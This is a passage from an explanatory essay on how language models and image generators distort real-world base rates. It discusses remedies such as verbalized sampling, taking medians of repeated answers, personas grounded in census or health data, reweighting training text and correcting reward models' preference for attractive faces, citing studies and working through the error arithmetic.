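Some errors come from asking for one example when the user needs to know about a population. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several possible answers with a probability for each, and software then draws one at random using those probabilities. GPT-4.1 left uninsured people out of the Colorado population it invented. If it had listed the types of insurance and given having none a probability of 8%, about 8 in every 100 people drawn this way would have been uninsured.

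This can restore the spread, but the result is only as accurate as the model's stated probabilities. In the loneliness study by Li, Rettinger and Beyer, models underestimated young people's loneliness even when asked for the whole distribution.

Asking for a distribution doesn't always help either. Suh and colleagues showed models five survey questions with the real results, then asked them to write out the distribution of answers to a similar question. For the largest Llama 3 model, the written distribution was at a distance of 0.166 from people's answers, compared with 0.138 when the researchers used the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. These models had no training in following instructions, and the required format may have confused them, so a chatbot might do better.

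### What a median can't remove

Another simple remedy is to ask the same question many times and take the median answer. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing LLM World Models* with questions such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They sampled 30 answers per question from each of ten models and also surveyed people. In the table, an error of 1 means the estimate was off by 100% of the true value.

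| Source of the estimates | Median | Most common answer | Mean | One answer at temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median worked best for every model, usually by a wide margin over the mean, which a single absurd answer can ruin. The difference was small for GPT-4, perhaps because its answers varied less.

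Taking the median of a model's answers reduces errors that differ from one answer to the next, but not an error that all the answers share. If the true rate of something is 20% and the model answers 28%, 31%, 35%, 38% and 90%, the median is 35%. That is closer than the mean of 44%, but still 15 points too high.

Taking more answers doesn't solve this. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve centered on 35%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how far off the median would typically be.

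| Number of answers | Random error left (points) | Shared error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 15 | 15.0 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. After 30 answers, almost all of it is the shared error, the kind that selective writing or a preference for pleasant answers would produce. Chuang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked models to predict Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 vote in each state. The median gave the best forecast of the methods they tried, but it still leaned toward the Democrats overall.

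Combining different models helps if their errors go in different directions. But all four models in Keough's study overstated depression, so the median of their estimates would have been too high. Repeated answers that agree closely may also make a user more confident in a wrong figure.

### Personas that start from real data

Researchers and companies that need a population of invented people can take some characteristics from real data and have a language model write the rest. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew basic profiles from census statistics and had a model add life experiences, interests and habits. They report that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the simulated personalities closer to those of real people at different ages.

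That seems to conflict with the election experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, in which model-written detail made the votes less realistic. The two studies measured different things, but the source of the detail probably matters too. Census data can fix the proportions of young and old people, but the model still chooses everything the census leaves out, so it can still make all of them cheerful.

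In *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025) based their invented people partly on real records. To test a chatbot that coaches people on sleep, they used data from 68 people who had worn smartwatches for four months, including the length and variability of their sleep, their weight category and their personality. A model then wrote each person's worries and goals. For a diabetes coach, they used health records and surveys from 345 people with the disease. They gave each invented person a specific obstacle to healthy living, sampled according to how common each kind of obstacle is.

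Expert raters strongly preferred conversations with the sleep users to those with users based on demographic data alone. In the diabetes test, 70% of judgements favoured the fuller version for showing the right obstacle, but the comparison was hardly fair because the researchers had specified the obstacle only for the fuller version.

When the models created users from demographics alone, without the health data, those users had too many problems with physical ability and motivation, and too few with their social and physical surroundings, compared with published research on people with such conditions. A company that tested its coach on them might conclude that patients mostly need encouragement, when many need time, money or help from their families. Published research may itself be selective, though, so it is an imperfect standard.

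This method also needs detailed data from a representative group of people. Sixty-eight smartwatch wearers don't represent everyone who sleeps badly, and a model that starts from their data will reproduce whatever is unusual about them.

### Reweighting the training text

If the problem starts with the training text, a developer could try to correct the text by dividing the influence of each mention of a rare case by its selection weight. In the worked example at the start, where that weight was 50, this would bring rare cases from 34% of mentions back to 1%.

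The difficulty is finding the 50. Rearranging the formula for mentions gives:

selection weight = (rare mentions / other mentions) / (rare people / other people)

The text supplies the first ratio, 5,000 to 9,900. The second is the real frequency, which the correction was meant to supply. Without it, the same text fits many different populations. The event could happen to 1% of people if the selection weight is 50, to about 5% if the weight is 10, or to 34% if the event is not over-reported.

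When the real frequency is known, adding a page that states it is usually easier than reweighting. Reweighting would be most useful where statistics are missing, if a developer could use a weight from a similar subject that has them. But weights vary a lot even within one subject. Estimates of the weight for homicide relative to heart disease range from about 100 to about 450. A developer who assumed 100 when the true weight was 450 would leave homicide 4.5 times too common relative to heart disease.

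Reweighting has other drawbacks. A news report about a murder also contains facts about courts, cities and families, and giving the report less weight in training would give those facts less weight too. Reweighting also can't restore people whom nobody wrote about, because there is no text about them to reweight. And a model doesn't simply copy the proportions of its text, as GPT-4's tuberculosis patients showed, so correcting those proportions might not correct its answers. No one seems to have published a test of a language model trained on text reweighted to match real populations.

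### Judging pictures without rewarding beauty

Preference training is easier to change than the training text, because developers write the instructions for raters. But in the study by Mannering and colleagues, asking raters about image quality instead of aesthetic preference made only a modest difference. On a simulated leaderboard, attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by 131 points when raters judged aesthetic preference and by 117 when they judged image quality.

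Other changes to the rating process might help more. ImageReward, the reward model with the weakest preference for attractive faces, was trained on data from raters who had to describe each image and score its quality before ranking it. Participants in Mannering and colleagues' study who took longer also seemed less biased, though that could be chance. Nobody has tested these changes separately.

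The researchers also corrected the reward models' scores after training:

corrected score = original score + *a* × attractiveness + *b*

A program estimates each face's attractiveness. The method then sets *a* and *b* so that the corrected score carries as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. The researchers set them using 1,000 images from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. For one reward model and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.35 before the correction and no higher than 0.11 after.

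Mannering and colleagues didn't train a generator on the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether its faces would look more ordinary. At best, the correction would stop preference training from making faces more attractive, but it would leave any excess attractiveness the generator had already learned from photographs.

### When the true rate is the wrong target

Mannering and colleagues wanted scores to depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Whether a model should follow real base rates also depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a detective story doesn't want nearly a third of the characters to die of heart disease, but a novelist who asks for a realistic village might. A researcher who uses a model's invented people as survey data needs the right proportions.

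Images of occupations are harder to correct, because a single picture can't show a proportion. About 20% of American software developers are women. A generator that always drew the most common kind of developer would never draw a woman, while one that matched the real proportions would draw a woman in about a fifth of its pictures. A school that wants to interest girls in programming might reasonably prefer half or more. Statistics can't determine whether that choice is right, but anyone who took the pictures as evidence of who works in software would be mistaken.

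When giving advice, a model should start from the base rate and then adjust for the user's circumstances. Suppose 10% of people of a certain age have a disease, and a user has a symptom that is nine times as common among people with the disease as among those without it. The symptom raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, so the user's chance of having the disease is 50%. A model that simply repeated the 10% figure would badly underestimate that chance. Similarly, the woman whose husband monitored her phone gains little from learning that most couples who argue stay together.

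Something can also be common without being good. Someone who feels ashamed of their weight may be comforted to learn that obesity is common, but they won't learn from that what weight would be healthy.

Even the national rate may be the wrong starting point. People who ask a chatbot whether their chest pain is serious, or whether they should leave their partner, are more likely to have a serious problem than people picked at random. The relevant rate is the one among people who would send that message, and population surveys don't measure it. The companies that run chatbots have the messages, but they rarely learn what was wrong with the people who sent them.
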